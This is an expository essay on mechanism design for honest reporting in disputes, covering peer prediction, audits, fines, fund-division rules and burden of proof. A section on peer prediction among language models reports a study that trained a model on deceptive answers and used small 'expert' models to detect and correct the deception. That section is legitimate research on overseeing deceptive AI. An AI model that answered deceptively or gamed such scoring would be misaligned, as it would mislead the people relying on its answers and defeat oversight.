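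The truth serum needs a large group, and it works only on average over the cases a person might face. A witness who knew that 90% of the others would say "damp" would score 0.59 by saying it too, whatever he saw, compared with an average of 0.37 for reporting what he saw. Witnesses who have talked to each other beforehand may know what the others will say.

### Side bets on somebody else's report

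Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that correlated information can also be used to get honest reports from a person who has a stake in the outcome. Suppose only the contractor knows whether the change to the kitchen cost him 30 units or 40, and an arbitrator reimburses whatever he claims. He would always claim 40. Now suppose another contractor made the same change next door and knows his own cost. The probability that the second contractor's cost was high is 60% if the first's was high and 40% if it was low.

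The arbitrator attaches a bet to any claim of 40. The contractor wins 20 if the second contractor reports a high cost and loses 30 if the second contractor reports a low one. An honest claimant has a 0.6 chance of winning, so he breaks even on average (0.6 × 20 = 0.4 × 30). A contractor who spent 30 and claims 40 expects to lose 10 on the bet, which cancels his gain from the lie. The arbitrator learns the true cost without paying extra on average.

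The bets grow as the correlation weakens. If the probabilities were 51% and 49%, the contractor would have to stand to win 245 or lose 255 to make the same 10-unit lie unprofitable. Large bets could also be needed if the cost could take many values, since a contractor who spent 30 and one who spent 31 expect almost the same report from next door.

The arbitrator must also know the probabilities. If it set the bet for a 60% correlation but an honest claimant had only an even chance of winning, he would lose 5 units on average. With a mediator, a party who loses the bet can reject the settlement, so Compte and Jehiel's result on vetoes applies, and some inefficiency remains whatever the correlation.

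### Why opponents make poor peers

The tilers have no interest in who gets the escrow money, so a loss of 3.6 units is enough to deter a false report. If the homeowner were one of the two inspectors and gained 30 units when the arbitrator believed "damp", the payment scale would have to rise from 10 to more than 83 to keep her honest. An honest report would then earn her about 70 units on average. An arbitrator with many witnesses could fund those payments by charging people whose reports don't affect the amounts. With only two parties and no outside money, it would have to charge the contractor, whose report helps set the amount.

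His report may also be useless for scoring hers. If he says "dry" whatever he finds, her finding doesn't help her predict his report, and no score based on his report can reward her honesty. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) makes the general point that when the report used for scoring is independent of what a person observed, a constant answer does at least as well as the truth. Opponents in a dispute are especially likely to give such reports.

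Neutral witnesses can fail too if they all rely on something that a party has tampered with. Three accountants who all work from the contractor's doctored invoice will agree with one another, and peer prediction will reward them for agreeing. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) studies this problem with measurements of carbon in soil, which moisture can distort. It proves that the measurements can expose tampering with the source only if the sensors are diverse. On 37,280 European soil samples, methods that did not account for the problem credited up to 57% too much carbon under a simulated change in moisture. A joint estimate was about seven times less sensitive to the change. However, it was less accurate when nobody had tampered, and its power to detect tampering was modest.

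### A language-model mechanism, premise by premise

Most witnesses describe events in ordinary prose instead of choosing between two words, as the tilers did. Della Penna (2024), in *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models*, proposes letting people report this way and having a language model choose both the outcome and the payments. If the outcome of interest will become observable, everyone's payment depends on how well the model forecasts it from all the reports. Otherwise, everyone's payment depends on how consistent the model judges the reports to be as a whole.

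Della Penna proves that honesty is an equilibrium if the reporters care only about their payments and any lie either contradicts the other people's honest reports or makes the forecast worse. The proof is only a few lines long because the premise about lies comes close to assuming the conclusion. A further premise, that the model understands the world well enough, ensures good outcomes.

The paper's example shows how demanding that premise is. Six people each receive a clue that is right two times out of three. Three of the clues are about one yes-or-no question and three are about another, and the model has to work out whether the two answers differ. No single clue helps with that, so nobody would have a reason to trade in a prediction market. The model can do better by reading all six clues, but even with perfect reasoning it would be right only 62% of the time. The three people with clues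 about the same question would all agree only a third of the time even if they were honest, so a contradiction is poor evidence of a lie. The mechanism works in this example if the true answer eventually comes out, because one person's lie would cut the forecast's accuracy from 62% to 54%.

The first premise is false in the kitchen dispute because the contractor wants the escrow money. Any payment for consistency has to outweigh what he could gain by lying. Della Penna leaves the problem of reporters who have a stake in the outcome to future work, but suggests that penalties could deter them from lying if the model can detect their lies.

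The second premise holds for only some facts in the dispute. If the homeowner falsely denies asking for the change, her account contradicts the contractor's honest one. The model can detect the contradiction but can't identify who lied, so it pays both of them less, much like a rule that fines both parties for disagreeing. The problem is worse for the contractor's costs, because if he spent 30 units and claims 45, nothing in the homeowner's account contradicts him. Della Penna acknowledges that a slight bias in an otherwise correct report must also be detectable, which means enough other people must hold every piece of information.

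A consistent false story also earns the full payment for consistency. Four subcontractors who worked on the site that week, have no claim on the money and had not been coached would come much closer to meeting the method's assumptions.

### Peer prediction among language models

In January 2026, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate and often much smaller model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The second model's score is

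log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer),

where the target is the model whose answer the expert predicts and the source is the one that earns the score. The expert never sees the correct answer. If all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays more on average. An answer that is the same whatever the question earns nothing, because it doesn't help to predict anything.

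The researchers used 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. For the training experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, one with a high peer-prediction score and one with a low one. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

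Direct judging did worse than chance at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends more on what it reads because it can't work out the answer alone, so an honest source helps it much more than a deceptive one.

Results varied a lot between pairings. One test compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model. An expert with 360 million parameters gave the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model the higher score on 80% of questions. But when the 3-billion-parameter model was the expert for a related 7-billion-parameter model, the honest copy scored higher on only 44%.

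If the expert's probabilities are exactly right, the formula gives both sides of a dispute equal scores for predicting each other, whoever is lying. This is because the contractor's account makes the homeowner's more likely by the same factor as hers makes his. A lie can still lower the liar's own score, which is what the theorem needs, but it lowers the honest party's score just as much. When the expert correctly picks out the liar, it must be using something other than this comparison, such as errors in its probabilities or the way deceptive answers read.

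In groups of four witnesses with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored lower when there was only one of them and higher when there were two or three. A much smaller expert did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four witnesses were deceptive. The theorems don't cover collusion.

The method also suits some subjects better than others. The correlation between average score and average accuracy across subject areas was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. I therefore expect it to work best on technical testimony, such as separate explanations of why a floor warped from five engineers who have never met. Testimony about who said what in the kitchen is more like the tasks where the scores were least useful, and those witnesses may also have a reason to lie.

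### Scoring what witnesses write

A score for free text has to reward what a witness knows without rewarding how well the statement is written. Lu and colleagues built an earlier version of peer prediction for written reviews of scientific papers, using a language model to estimate how much one review helps to predict another. A second version gives credit only for what a review adds to the paper's abstract. Both versions gave human reviews the highest average scores, followed by reviews from GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5. A mediator could similarly give a witness no credit for anything that can already be predicted from the agreed case file.

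Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, compared several ways of scoring a text against a reference text on the same subject. They tried to raise the scores without adding information, for instance by rephrasing the text, padding it with empty sentences or making its claims more extreme. When a language model judged the texts directly, these tricks worked in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, depending on the model.

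The researchers' best method splits the reference into single statements and asks a model whether the text supports each one. It then subtracts the support that the same text gives to statements from an unrelated reference, so generic prose scores low. None of the 30 manipulation tests raised its scores. It also penalised the loss of information in 34 of 37 tests, for example when half the sentences were deleted. However, its scores matched human ratings of quality less closely than those from direct judging.

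The tests used tricks fixed in advance, and Xu and colleagues say future tests should include an adversary who searches for new ones. A lawyer preparing a witness would be such an adversary. The method also assumes that the text and the reference are independent accounts of the same thing, so it does not cover two witnesses who rehearsed together.

*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) describes a proper scoring rule for prose that doesn't need a second report to compare against, but it requires the truth to become known eventually. If it doesn't, a text can earn credit only for what the reference text covers.

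## Checking some claims and penalising false ones

The contractor spent 30 units on the change to the kitchen and would like to claim 45. The arbitrator could pay a surveyor to price the work, rather than compare his claim with other people's reports. An audit is a check of this kind, which reveals whether a report was true. (Evidence that the parties choose to produce raises different problems.) Since every audit costs money, the arbitrator needs to find out how few are enough.

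Let G be what a lie gains if nobody checks it, and p what it costs the liar, compared with honesty, if an audit catches it. If the arbitrator audits with probability q, the lie brings (1 − q)G − qp on average. Lying doesn't pay if

q ≥ G/(G + p).

The contractor gains 15 units by lying. If the arbitrator pays a caught liar his true cost and fines him 15, it has to audit half of all claims of 45 to remove the expected gain. A fine of 5 would raise that share to three-quarters, and a fine of 135 would lower it to a tenth. Claims of 30 need no audits, because nobody gains by understating his costs. These figures assume that people care only about money, so fewer audits should be enough for those who dislike lying.

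If the arbitrator audits at a rate of exactly G/(G + p), the contractor gains as much from lying as from honesty and has no reason to prefer honesty. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) assume that claimants who are indifferent in this way do whatever is worst for the agency that audits them. In one of their examples, the agency pays 1 to applicants with a weak case and 2 to those with a strong one, an audit costs 1, and a caught liar pays 4. If the agency audits a quarter of the strong claims, weak applicants do equally well by lying or telling the truth. If they all lie, the agency's average payoff is 0.25. With slightly more audits, they all tell the truth and the payoff rises to almost 1.9. An arbitrator should therefore audit a little more often than the formula requires.

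The arbitrator also has to keep auditing even when it seems pointless. If the rule works, nobody lies, and every audit confirms an honest claim. Unless the arbitrator has committed to auditing, it will be tempted to save the surveyor's fee, and once the parties expect it to skip audits, they have an incentive to lie again.

### From debt contracts to disputed prizes

The idea of economising on checks goes back to *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979). In that model, only the owner of some wealth knows how much there is, unless somebody pays to verify it. This helps to explain why so many contracts are plain debt. A lender owed a fixed sum needs to inspect the borrower's books only when the borrower reports that there isn't enough to pay it. The lender therefore checks only the reports that would cost it money, just as the arbitrator audits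 claims of 45 but not claims of 30.

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) considers parties who compete for the same thing and, unlike Townsend's, cannot pay each other. Suppose two former business partners both want the lease of their shop, and an arbitrator wants to give it to whichever of them will make better use of it. Each partner knows how well they would use it, a value equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a check costs 8 on the same scale. The best rule names one partner in advance as the favoured one. If the other partner reports less than 40, the favoured partner gets the lease and the arbitrator checks nobody. Otherwise the arbitrator checks whoever reported the higher value, and that partner gets the lease if the report was true.

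When the other partner reports exactly 40, handing over the lease without a check yields 50 on average. Checking the higher claim yields the same, 58 minus 8 for the check. The rule leads to a check in 60% of cases and yields 60.8 on average after subtracting 8 for each check, compared with 58.7 for checking the higher claim every time and 50 for tossing a coin.

The rule needs no fine, because a partner can win by exaggerating only when the arbitrator would check the claim. However, other things being equal, the rule favours the partner who is more expensive to check. That could reward a party for keeping disorganised accounts, if it had time to do so before the arbitrator chose.

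A tribunal may have a fixed number of surveyors rather than pay for each audit. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) studies an authority that can check fewer applicants than it has prizes to award, such as an immigration office that can vet only some of the people who receive its work permits. Because some winners go unchecked, the office has to reserve some permits for a lottery to keep weak applicants honest. This works only on average over the rivals an applicant might face, because an applicant who knew that strong rivals would take every permit would have nothing to lose by exaggerating.

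### Why the fine can't simply be enormous

According to the formula, an arbitrator who audits one claim in a hundred can deter a 15-unit lie with a fine of 1,485 units. But the dispute is over 100 units, and the contractor may be unable to pay a fine that large, in which case it wouldn't deter him.

Mediators are in a weaker position still, because a party who hasn't agreed to a fine in advance can walk out instead of paying it. If the contractor expects 55 from an honest settlement and 45 from court, being caught lying can cost him at most 10. The mediator then has to audit at least half of the time to deter a lie that would raise his share from 55 to 65, however large the announced fine.

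Real penalties are often far smaller than the formula would allow, as two examples from Das and colleagues show. Virginia charges a driver who evades a toll the toll itself plus a fee of up to $100. The maximum fee would deter someone from dodging a $5 toll if the state caught at least one evader in 21. China fines companies five to ten times their turnover from an unlicensed export, so at the top rate the authorities need to catch at least one violator in ten to deter violations.

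A very large fine would also punish honest mistakes. A contractor who adds up his receipts wrongly and claims 45 looks much the same to a surveyor as one who padded the bill. Or the surveyor may have made the mistake.

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, add that courts may side with the person who was caught, and that a winner often enjoys a prize for some time before anyone can take it back. In their model, an authority awards a prize, later learns whether the winner lied, and can then destroy only a fraction of the prize's value. If it can destroy 60%, the weakest applicant's chance of winning must be at least 40% of the strongest applicant's. Otherwise the weakest would do better to pose as the strongest and accept the penalty. When there are many applicants, the best rule is to shortlist everyone above a threshold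 and some of those below it, then draw a winner at random. The authority must therefore give less weight to applicants' claims when penalties are limited.

### How the division rule sets the temptation to lie

An arbitrator can also reduce G, the gain from lying, by changing how claims affect awards. Ertemel (2026), in *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards*, asks which way of dividing a limited fund needs the fewest audits. Suppose the contractor's firm fails and leaves 3 units for two unpaid subcontractors. Documents establish that the firm owes each of them 1 unit. Each may also be owed 2 more, which the arbitrator can verify only with an audit, so each claims either 1 or 3. Audits are always accurate. If an audit shows that a claim is false, the arbitrator reduces it to 1 and fines the subcontractor 1.

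Proportional division gives each claimant the same fraction of their claim. Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. If there are 3 units to divide and the claims are 3 and 1, proportional division pays 2.25 and 0.75, while equal awards pays 2 and 1. If each party claims 1, both rules pay the claims in full and the arbitrator keeps the remaining unit.

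| Rule | The other side claims | Award for claiming 3 | Award for claiming 1 | Gain from a false 3 | Audit probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Proportional | 1 | 2.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Equal awards | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Proportional | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

Proportional division makes lying more tempting in both situations. If the other side claims 1, a subcontractor who falsely claims 3 gets part of the other side's documented unit. If the other side claims 3, he loses part of his own unit by honestly claiming 1.

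Ertemel proves that no rule needs fewer audits than equal awards if it treats equal claims equally, never pays more than a claim, and leaves money over only when it has paid every claim in full. Suppose the fund is too small to pay every claim, and R units remain after setting aside each claimant's documented amount. Those who claim only that amount can't receive more than it, so all of R must go to the people with high claims. If there are m of them, each gets at least R/m on top of the documented amount. A false high claim therefore gains at least R/m, and exactly R/m under equal awards. Equal awards is the only rule that needs the fewest audits in every situation. A larger fine reduces the number of audits but doesn't change which rule is best.

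The saving is modest, and people with large genuine claims receive less. In the example, a subcontractor who is owed 3 gets 2 under equal awards instead of 2.25 when the other claims 1, and the arbitrator saves one audit in ten. That alone is a weak reason to abandon proportional division, but the argument for equal awards is stronger when audits are expensive and many people inflate their claims. Ertemel mentions asbestos compensation trusts, which assign standard values using medical and exposure criteria and assess other factors in individual reviews.

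### Auditing both or neither

When several people may be lying, the arbitrator must also consider which claims to audit together. In Ertemel's own example, the fund holds 4 units and everything else stays the same. Two people who make high claims then get 2 units each, and the formula requires the arbitrator to audit each claim with probability one half.

Suppose both subcontractors are really owed 1, and one of them knows that the other is going to lie. Honesty brings him 1. If he lies too, and the arbitrator tosses a separate coin for each claim, four outcomes are equally likely:

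- The arbitrator audits neither claim, and he gets 2.
- It audits only the other claim and reduces it to 1, so he gets 3.
- It audits only his claim, so he gets 1 and pays the fine, which leaves him with nothing.
- It audits both, which also leaves him with nothing.

He averages 1.25 by lying, so he lies. The problem is the second outcome, in which one liar profits because the audit caught the other. If the arbitrator instead tosses a single coin to decide whether to audit both claims or neither, lying yields 2 half of the time and nothing the other half, which averages 1, the same as honesty. The expected number of audits is still one. If the arbitrator decided on each audit separately, it would have to audit each claim about 62% of the time to make lying no better than honesty.

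### When honest claimants pay for proof

Claimants in Ertemel's model pay nothing when an audit confirms an honest claim, but in real disputes claimants pay lawyers and experts. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026) include these costs in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, published the same month, and so reach a much less favourable verdict on equal awards. In their model, each unit of a true claim costs a fixed amount to support, and each unit of a false claim costs at least as much because it also brings investigations and penalties.

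Claimants are honest if supporting another unit of a true claim never costs more than the unit adds to the award, and supporting a unit of a false claim always costs at least what it adds. If the first condition fails, people will claim too little, and if the second fails, they will claim too much.

Suppose the fund holds 100 units and the true claims are 90 and 60. The equal awards rule pays each claimant 50. The first claimant would also get 50 by claiming only 50, so if proof costs 5% of the amount claimed, he will leave out 40 units to save 2. Proportional division fails to ensure honesty when one claim is almost as large as the fund and the other is tiny, because the last units of the large claim then add almost nothing to the award. Zumer and colleagues prove that neither rule can guarantee honesty if proving an honest claim costs anything.

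For two claimants, the best rule is the Talmud's rule for a contested garment. Each side concedes to the other whatever it doesn't claim, and the two split the rest equally. If they claim 90 and 60 of a total of 100, the first concedes 10 and the second concedes 40. They split the remaining 50, so the first gets 65 and the second gets 35. Each extra unit claimed gains the claimant exactly half a unit, so claimants are honest whenever supporting a true claim costs at most 50% of the amount claimed and supporting a false one costs at least 50%. No other rule works for such a wide range of costs.

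The requirements get harder to meet as the number of claimants grows. With N claimants, the best available rule pays everyone at least 1/N of their claim and otherwise divides losses equally. Claimants report honestly under this rule if true claims cost at most 1/N to support and false ones cost at least 1 − 1/N. For ten claimants, those limits are 10% and 90%.

The two papers differ on equal awards because a small reward for claiming more discourages honest claims as well as false ones. In the fund of 3 units, a subcontractor who is owed 3 gains only 0.5 by saying so when the other also claims 3. If proving his claim cost 0.6, he wouldn't make it, but under proportional division he would gain 0.75 and still go ahead. Equal awards therefore suits disputes in which the arbitrator pays for verification, and is risky where the parties pay.

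### Leaving small claims alone

The arbitrator can avoid more audits by paying small claims without checking them. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) develops such a rule for students who report their own scores on a home exam. The rule works equally well for an arbitrator who reimburses costs between 0 and 100 units.

The arbitrator chooses a cutoff, γ. Anyone who claims γ or less receives γ and faces no audit. The arbitrator audits a larger claim, t, with probability

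(t − γ)/(t + ξ),

and pays it in full unless an audit shows that it is false. A caught liar loses the whole award and pays a fine of ξ.

Suppose the cutoff is 20 and the arbitrator can't impose a fine, so ξ is zero. It audits a claim of 45 with probability 25/45, or 56%. A liar who claims 45 gets 45 if there is no audit and nothing otherwise, an average of 20. Every other false claim above the cutoff also averages 20. A contractor who spent 30 therefore gets 30 by being honest and an average of 20 by lying. One who spent 12 averages 20 whether they lie or not, which is 8 more than they spent.

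A higher cutoff means fewer audits and more overpayment. If costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the trade-off looks like this:

| Cutoff | Average overpayment | Claims audited, no fine | Claims audited, fine of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 67% | 24% |
| 20 | 2 | 48% | 19% |
| 40 | 8 | 23% | 10% |

Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule improves on this trade-off if honesty must be a best choice whatever others report, honest people must never receive less than they are due, and the fine has a fixed maximum. This holds for every distribution of costs. The arbitrator needs to know the distribution only to choose a good cutoff, not to keep people honest. A platform with many claims can estimate the distribution from the reports, using everybody else's reports to set each person's cutoff. With 200 claims, this adds at most half a unit to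 the average overpayment.

The rule works best when few people have very low values. For American SAT scores, it would keep the average error below 5% of the grade while checking 20% of students. In a tax example with 2013 American incomes, nobody owes more than 40% of their income, so an authority could charge everyone the correct tax by auditing 30% of people and taking the whole income of those who cheat. If it capped the tax rate at 25%, it could audit 14.6% of people and lose an average of 0.3% of income.

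In the kitchen dispute, any overpayment would come out of the homeowner's share of the escrow money. She might accept overpaying by 2 units in return for fewer surveyors' bills, but 8 would be hard to justify.

### Audits that give only a rough answer

The cutoff rule depends on exact audits. A surveyor may well price work that cost 60 at 50 or 70, so a rule that punished every mismatch would punish nearly everyone. Meir and colleagues therefore use proper scoring rules to build versions of the cutoff rule for audits that are right only on average.

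In the simplest, the linear version, the arbitrator audits a claim of 60 with 60% probability, a claim of 80 with 80% probability, and so on. If it doesn't audit, it pays the claim plus 25. If it does, it pays twice the surveyor's estimate minus 75. With amounts written as fractions of 100, a contractor whose true cost is t and who claims r gets an average of

¼ + 2rt − r²,

which is highest when r equals t. If he spent 60 and says so, he averages 61. If he claims 80, he averages 57.

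But an honest party can now lose out in an individual case. A contractor who truthfully claims 60 gets 85 without an audit and, on average, 45 with one. If costs are uniformly distributed, the arbitrator audits half of all claims and overpays by 8.3 units on average. With exact audits, the cutoff rule overpays by about the same amount on average, but it audits only 23% of claims and needs no fine.

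A polynomial version can reduce both the audits and the overpayment, but it exposes honest people to very large risks. With one choice of settings, the arbitrator audits a third of claims and overpays by only 4.8 units on average. But a contractor who spent 60 and says so must pay about 205 units if he is audited, even if the surveyor's estimate is exactly right, and receives about 230 if he is not. Honesty is still his best choice on average, but no sensible person would accept that risk in a dispute over 100 units.

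A final version needs no audits if everyone is honest, but the arbitrator must know the exact number of claimants of each kind. If more people claim to belong to a group than actually do, the arbitrator audits the highest such group. Meir and colleagues call this a toy mechanism and think an arbitrator is unlikely to have such exact knowledge.

### When audits become cheap but fallible

Suppose a program can compare an invoice with market prices, delivery notes and photographs for almost nothing. It flags 80% of padded claims, but also 10% of honest ones. The arbitrator treats a flagged claim of 45 as false, pays 30 and imposes a fine. A lie that isn't flagged still gains 15, and the arbitrator can deter lying with various combinations of scans and fines. The table shows what happens to an honest contractor who spent 45.

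| Claims scanned | Fine | Chance of a wrongful flag | Loss if flagged | Average loss | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 135 | 1.25% | 150 | 1.9 | Breaks even |
| 62.5% | 15 | 6.25% | 30 | 1.9 | Breaks even |
| 100% | 3.75 | 10% | 18.75 | 1.9 | Breaks even |
| 100% | 15 | 10% | 30 | 3 | No |
| 100% | 135 | 10% | 150 | 15 | No |

In the first three rows, the honest contractor loses an average of 1.9 units, which is the gain from the lie multiplied by 10/80, the ratio of the program's two flagging rates. Only a more accurate program can reduce that average, but the arbitrator can choose how the loss is distributed. Scanning more often with smaller fines means that many honest people each lose a little, while scanning less often with larger fines means that a few face ruinous losses.

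The last two rows show the danger when audits are easy to run. An arbitrator that checks everything but keeps a fine designed for occasional audits gains no useful deterrence. With a fine of 135, the honest contractor loses 15 on average, as much as the extra cost he was trying to recover, so he would do just as well claiming 30.

In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) prove a similar result for firms that screen applicants. If deterring liars is worthwhile, accuracy is highest at the audit rate that just deters them. Above that rate, audits harm only honest applicants, who stop applying if the rate is high enough.

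They also show that if a firm doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, it prefers the harshest penalty it can impose and very few audits, because audits cost it money. Society does better with more audits and milder penalties if the harm from a wrongful penalty grows faster than the penalty itself. In their formula, the best penalty for society falls as audits get cheaper. A platform that adopts cheaper AI audits should therefore cut its fines, and it may need outside pressure to do so.

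Averages can also hide which parties the program's mistakes harm. If it tends to wrongly flag handwritten invoices, the same small firms will pay fines repeatedly. And if the fines do deter everyone from lying, every flag is a false alarm, so an arbitrator that fines people solely because the program flagged them will fine only innocent people.

Das and colleagues suggest a safer role for AI, choosing a limited number of claims for people to audit. Suppose human surveyors are always right and the fine is 15. Without the program, they would have to check half of all claims of 45. The program flags 80% of liars, so surveyors need to check only 62.5% of flagged claims to catch the same half of the liars. If everyone is honest, the program flags 10% of claims and surveyors check 6.25%, an eighth as many as without it, and nobody is fined by mistake.

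This saving lasts only as long as the program keeps flagging liars. Contractors who send in many invoices will learn which ones it lets through. If that halves its detection rate to 40%, surveyors who check every flagged claim will catch only 40% of lies, too few for a fine of 15 to deter a 15-unit lie. The arbitrator would then have to raise the fine to at least 22.5 or go back to checking some unflagged claims at random.

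## Documents, the burden of proof and cross-examination

An arbitrator can leave the parties to prove their claims instead of sending a surveyor. The contractor has a reason to produce an invoice that supports his figure, and the homeowner a text message that undermines it. Economists call such material hard evidence if a party can hold it back but can't fake it. With hard evidence, the arbitrator's main worry is what a party has left out.

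### When silence amounts to an admission

Suppose the change to the kitchen cost the contractor 10, 20, 30 or 40 units, all equally likely. He has a genuine invoice for the exact amount, and the arbitrator awards whatever it believes he spent. If it read nothing into a missing invoice, a contractor who showed none would get the average, 25. A contractor who spent 30 or 40 would do better by showing his invoice. But then one who shows nothing must have spent 10 or 20, so his award falls to 15. A contractor who spent 20 would then show his invoice too, so the arbitrator can conclude that one who shows nothing spent 10.

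This process is called unravelling. It gives the arbitrator the true cost without audits or fines, but it needs all of these premises:

- The contractor can't forge or alter an invoice.
- The arbitrator knows that he has one.
- Showing it costs him next to nothing.
- The arbitrator knows that he wants the figure to be high. If he might want it low for tax reasons, silence could hide a large cost as easily as a small one.
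- The arbitrator draws the right conclusion from silence, and the contractor expects it to.

The second premise often fails, because people lose invoices. If contractors have their invoices only half the time, some who show nothing are honest people who spent 40. The arbitrator has to average them with those who are hiding a low figure.

| Chance that he has the invoice | Contractors who show it if they can | Award without an invoice |
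|---|---|---|
| 100% | Those who spent 20, 30 or 40 | 10 |
| 90% | Those who spent 20, 30 or 40 | 14.6 |
| 50% | Those who spent 30 or 40 | 21.7 |

In the last row, a contractor who spent 10 and hides his invoice collects 21.7, the same as one who spent 40 and lost his. If contractors keep better records, fewer of them can hide a low figure, but an honest contractor who lost his invoice does even worse, because the arbitrator has less reason to believe him. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, found that the unravelling argument does not hold when an arbitrator can verify what the parties submit but not what they know.

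Arbitrators can restore some of that force by finding out which documents each party holds. They can order a party to produce a document and draw an adverse inference if it refuses. A mediator has no such power, but it could ask both sides to list their documents at the start, before either has worked out which ones will hurt its case.

### What an opponent adds

The homeowner wants the cost to be low, so she would produce the invoices that the contractor would hide. If both have a copy, the arbitrator doesn't need to reason about silence. It can start from any figure, say 25, and wait for someone to correct it. The contractor will do so if the true cost is 40, and the homeowner will if it is 10. Gentzkow and Kamenica attribute the general condition to Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, who showed in 1986 that the parties reveal everything if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants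 it known and can prove it.

Competition between the parties is less powerful than this example suggests. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need opposed parties, and that opposition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed one.

When either side may lack the document, the arbitrator needs a rule for cases in which nobody produces anything. Suppose a camera on site recorded the conversation about the change. The contractor has a copy with probability v and the homeowner with probability u, independently of each other. Let p be the probability that she asked for the change. If she did, he will produce the recording if he can. If she didn't, she will. Should the arbitrator see no recording, it can make two kinds of mistake:

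- If it rules for the homeowner, it is wrong when she did ask and he has no copy, which has probability p(1 − v).
- If it rules for the contractor, it is wrong when she didn't ask and she has no copy, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − u).

The burden of proof determines which party loses when neither has proved anything. To minimise mistakes, the arbitrator should put it on the contractor when p(1 − v), the chance of a mistake if he carries it, is smaller than the chance of a mistake if she does. If p is one half, he has a copy 80% of the time and she has one 60% of the time, putting the burden on him leads to mistakes in 10% of disputes, against 20% if it falls on her. So when the odds are equal at the outset, the party more likely to have the evidence should carry the burden. But if the arbitrator in this example already thinks there is a 75% chance that she asked, the burden should fall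 on her.

This choice makes hearing two biased parties better than investigating alone in Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998). Shin assumed that the arbitrator would be as well informed, on average, as the parties, and still found the adversarial procedure strictly superior. In the recording example, an arbitrator who searched alone and found the recording 70% of the time would have to guess in the remaining cases, and would be wrong in 15% of disputes, compared with 10% under the adversarial procedure. In this simple version, that advantage disappears if both parties are equally likely to have a copy, because their silence then gives no evidence about what happened.

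### The same file can win or lose

*Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2007) applies similar reasoning to negligence, using the example of a patient suing a doctor. Both sides always have a basic file, and each may also have a further one. The aim is to give doctors the best incentive to take care, which isn't quite the same as minimising the court's mistakes, but the burden of proof again tends to fall on the better-informed party.

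In one of their numerical examples, the basic file, taken at face value, is 1.7 times as likely to arise if the doctor was careless as if he was careful, so he would lose on the usual civil standard. But if the patient has access to the further file 80% of the time and the doctor 60%, the ratio falls to 0.95 and the doctor should win, because a patient with that much access would probably have produced any damning evidence that existed. If the percentages are reversed, the ratio rises to 3.1.

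These presumptions can be self-fulfilling. If a court finds against doctors on the basic file alone, any doctor with a good answer will produce it, so a doctor's silence suggests carelessness. If the court doesn't, doctors have no reason to spend money on an answer, and their silence means little. Demougin and Fluet show that both patterns can be stable under the same rules of proof when each side is likely to have the further file, and that one of them gives doctors worse incentives.

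Their remedy is either to fix the burden in advance for a whole class of cases, or to let the judge announce partway through how the case will be decided unless someone produces more evidence. German judges give such hints. If the announcement is binding, only the better pattern remains. An AI arbitrator could easily do this by telling the contractor that he will lose the claim for 30 units unless he produces an invoice. Parties who use the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator never see its analysis, so they can't respond to gaps it finds in the file. There is a reason to keep the analysis secret when parties could reshape their accounts to fit a hint, but it is much weaker when the hint calls for documents they can't fake.

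As Garnett explains in *Demystifying the Burden of Proof in International Arbitration*, the burden of proof indicates which facts a party must prove to sustain its claim or defence. Courts depart from this rule when one side can't get the evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) gives the example of *res ipsa loquitur*, which relaxes what a claimant must produce when the defendant is better placed to explain what happened. A party who can't afford to gather the evidence is in much the same position as one who doesn't have it.

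These rules work only if the decision-maker notices when a fact is unproven. A program that always picks the more plausible story in effect applies no burden of proof. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that an AI system that decided on insufficient evidence, instead of applying the burden of proof, would undermine procedural justice.

### When anyone can make a receipt

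Parties can now use image generators to fake photographs and receipts. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported on an Airbnb host in New York who claimed more than £12,000 from a guest, using pictures of a cracked coffee table as evidence. The guest noticed that the damage looked different in two pictures of the same table. Airbnb at first told her to pay more than £5,000, but reversed the decision after she appealed and the newspaper asked about the case. AppZen, which checks expense claims, told the *Financial Times* that AI-made receipts accounted for about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted in September 2025, up from none a year earlier.

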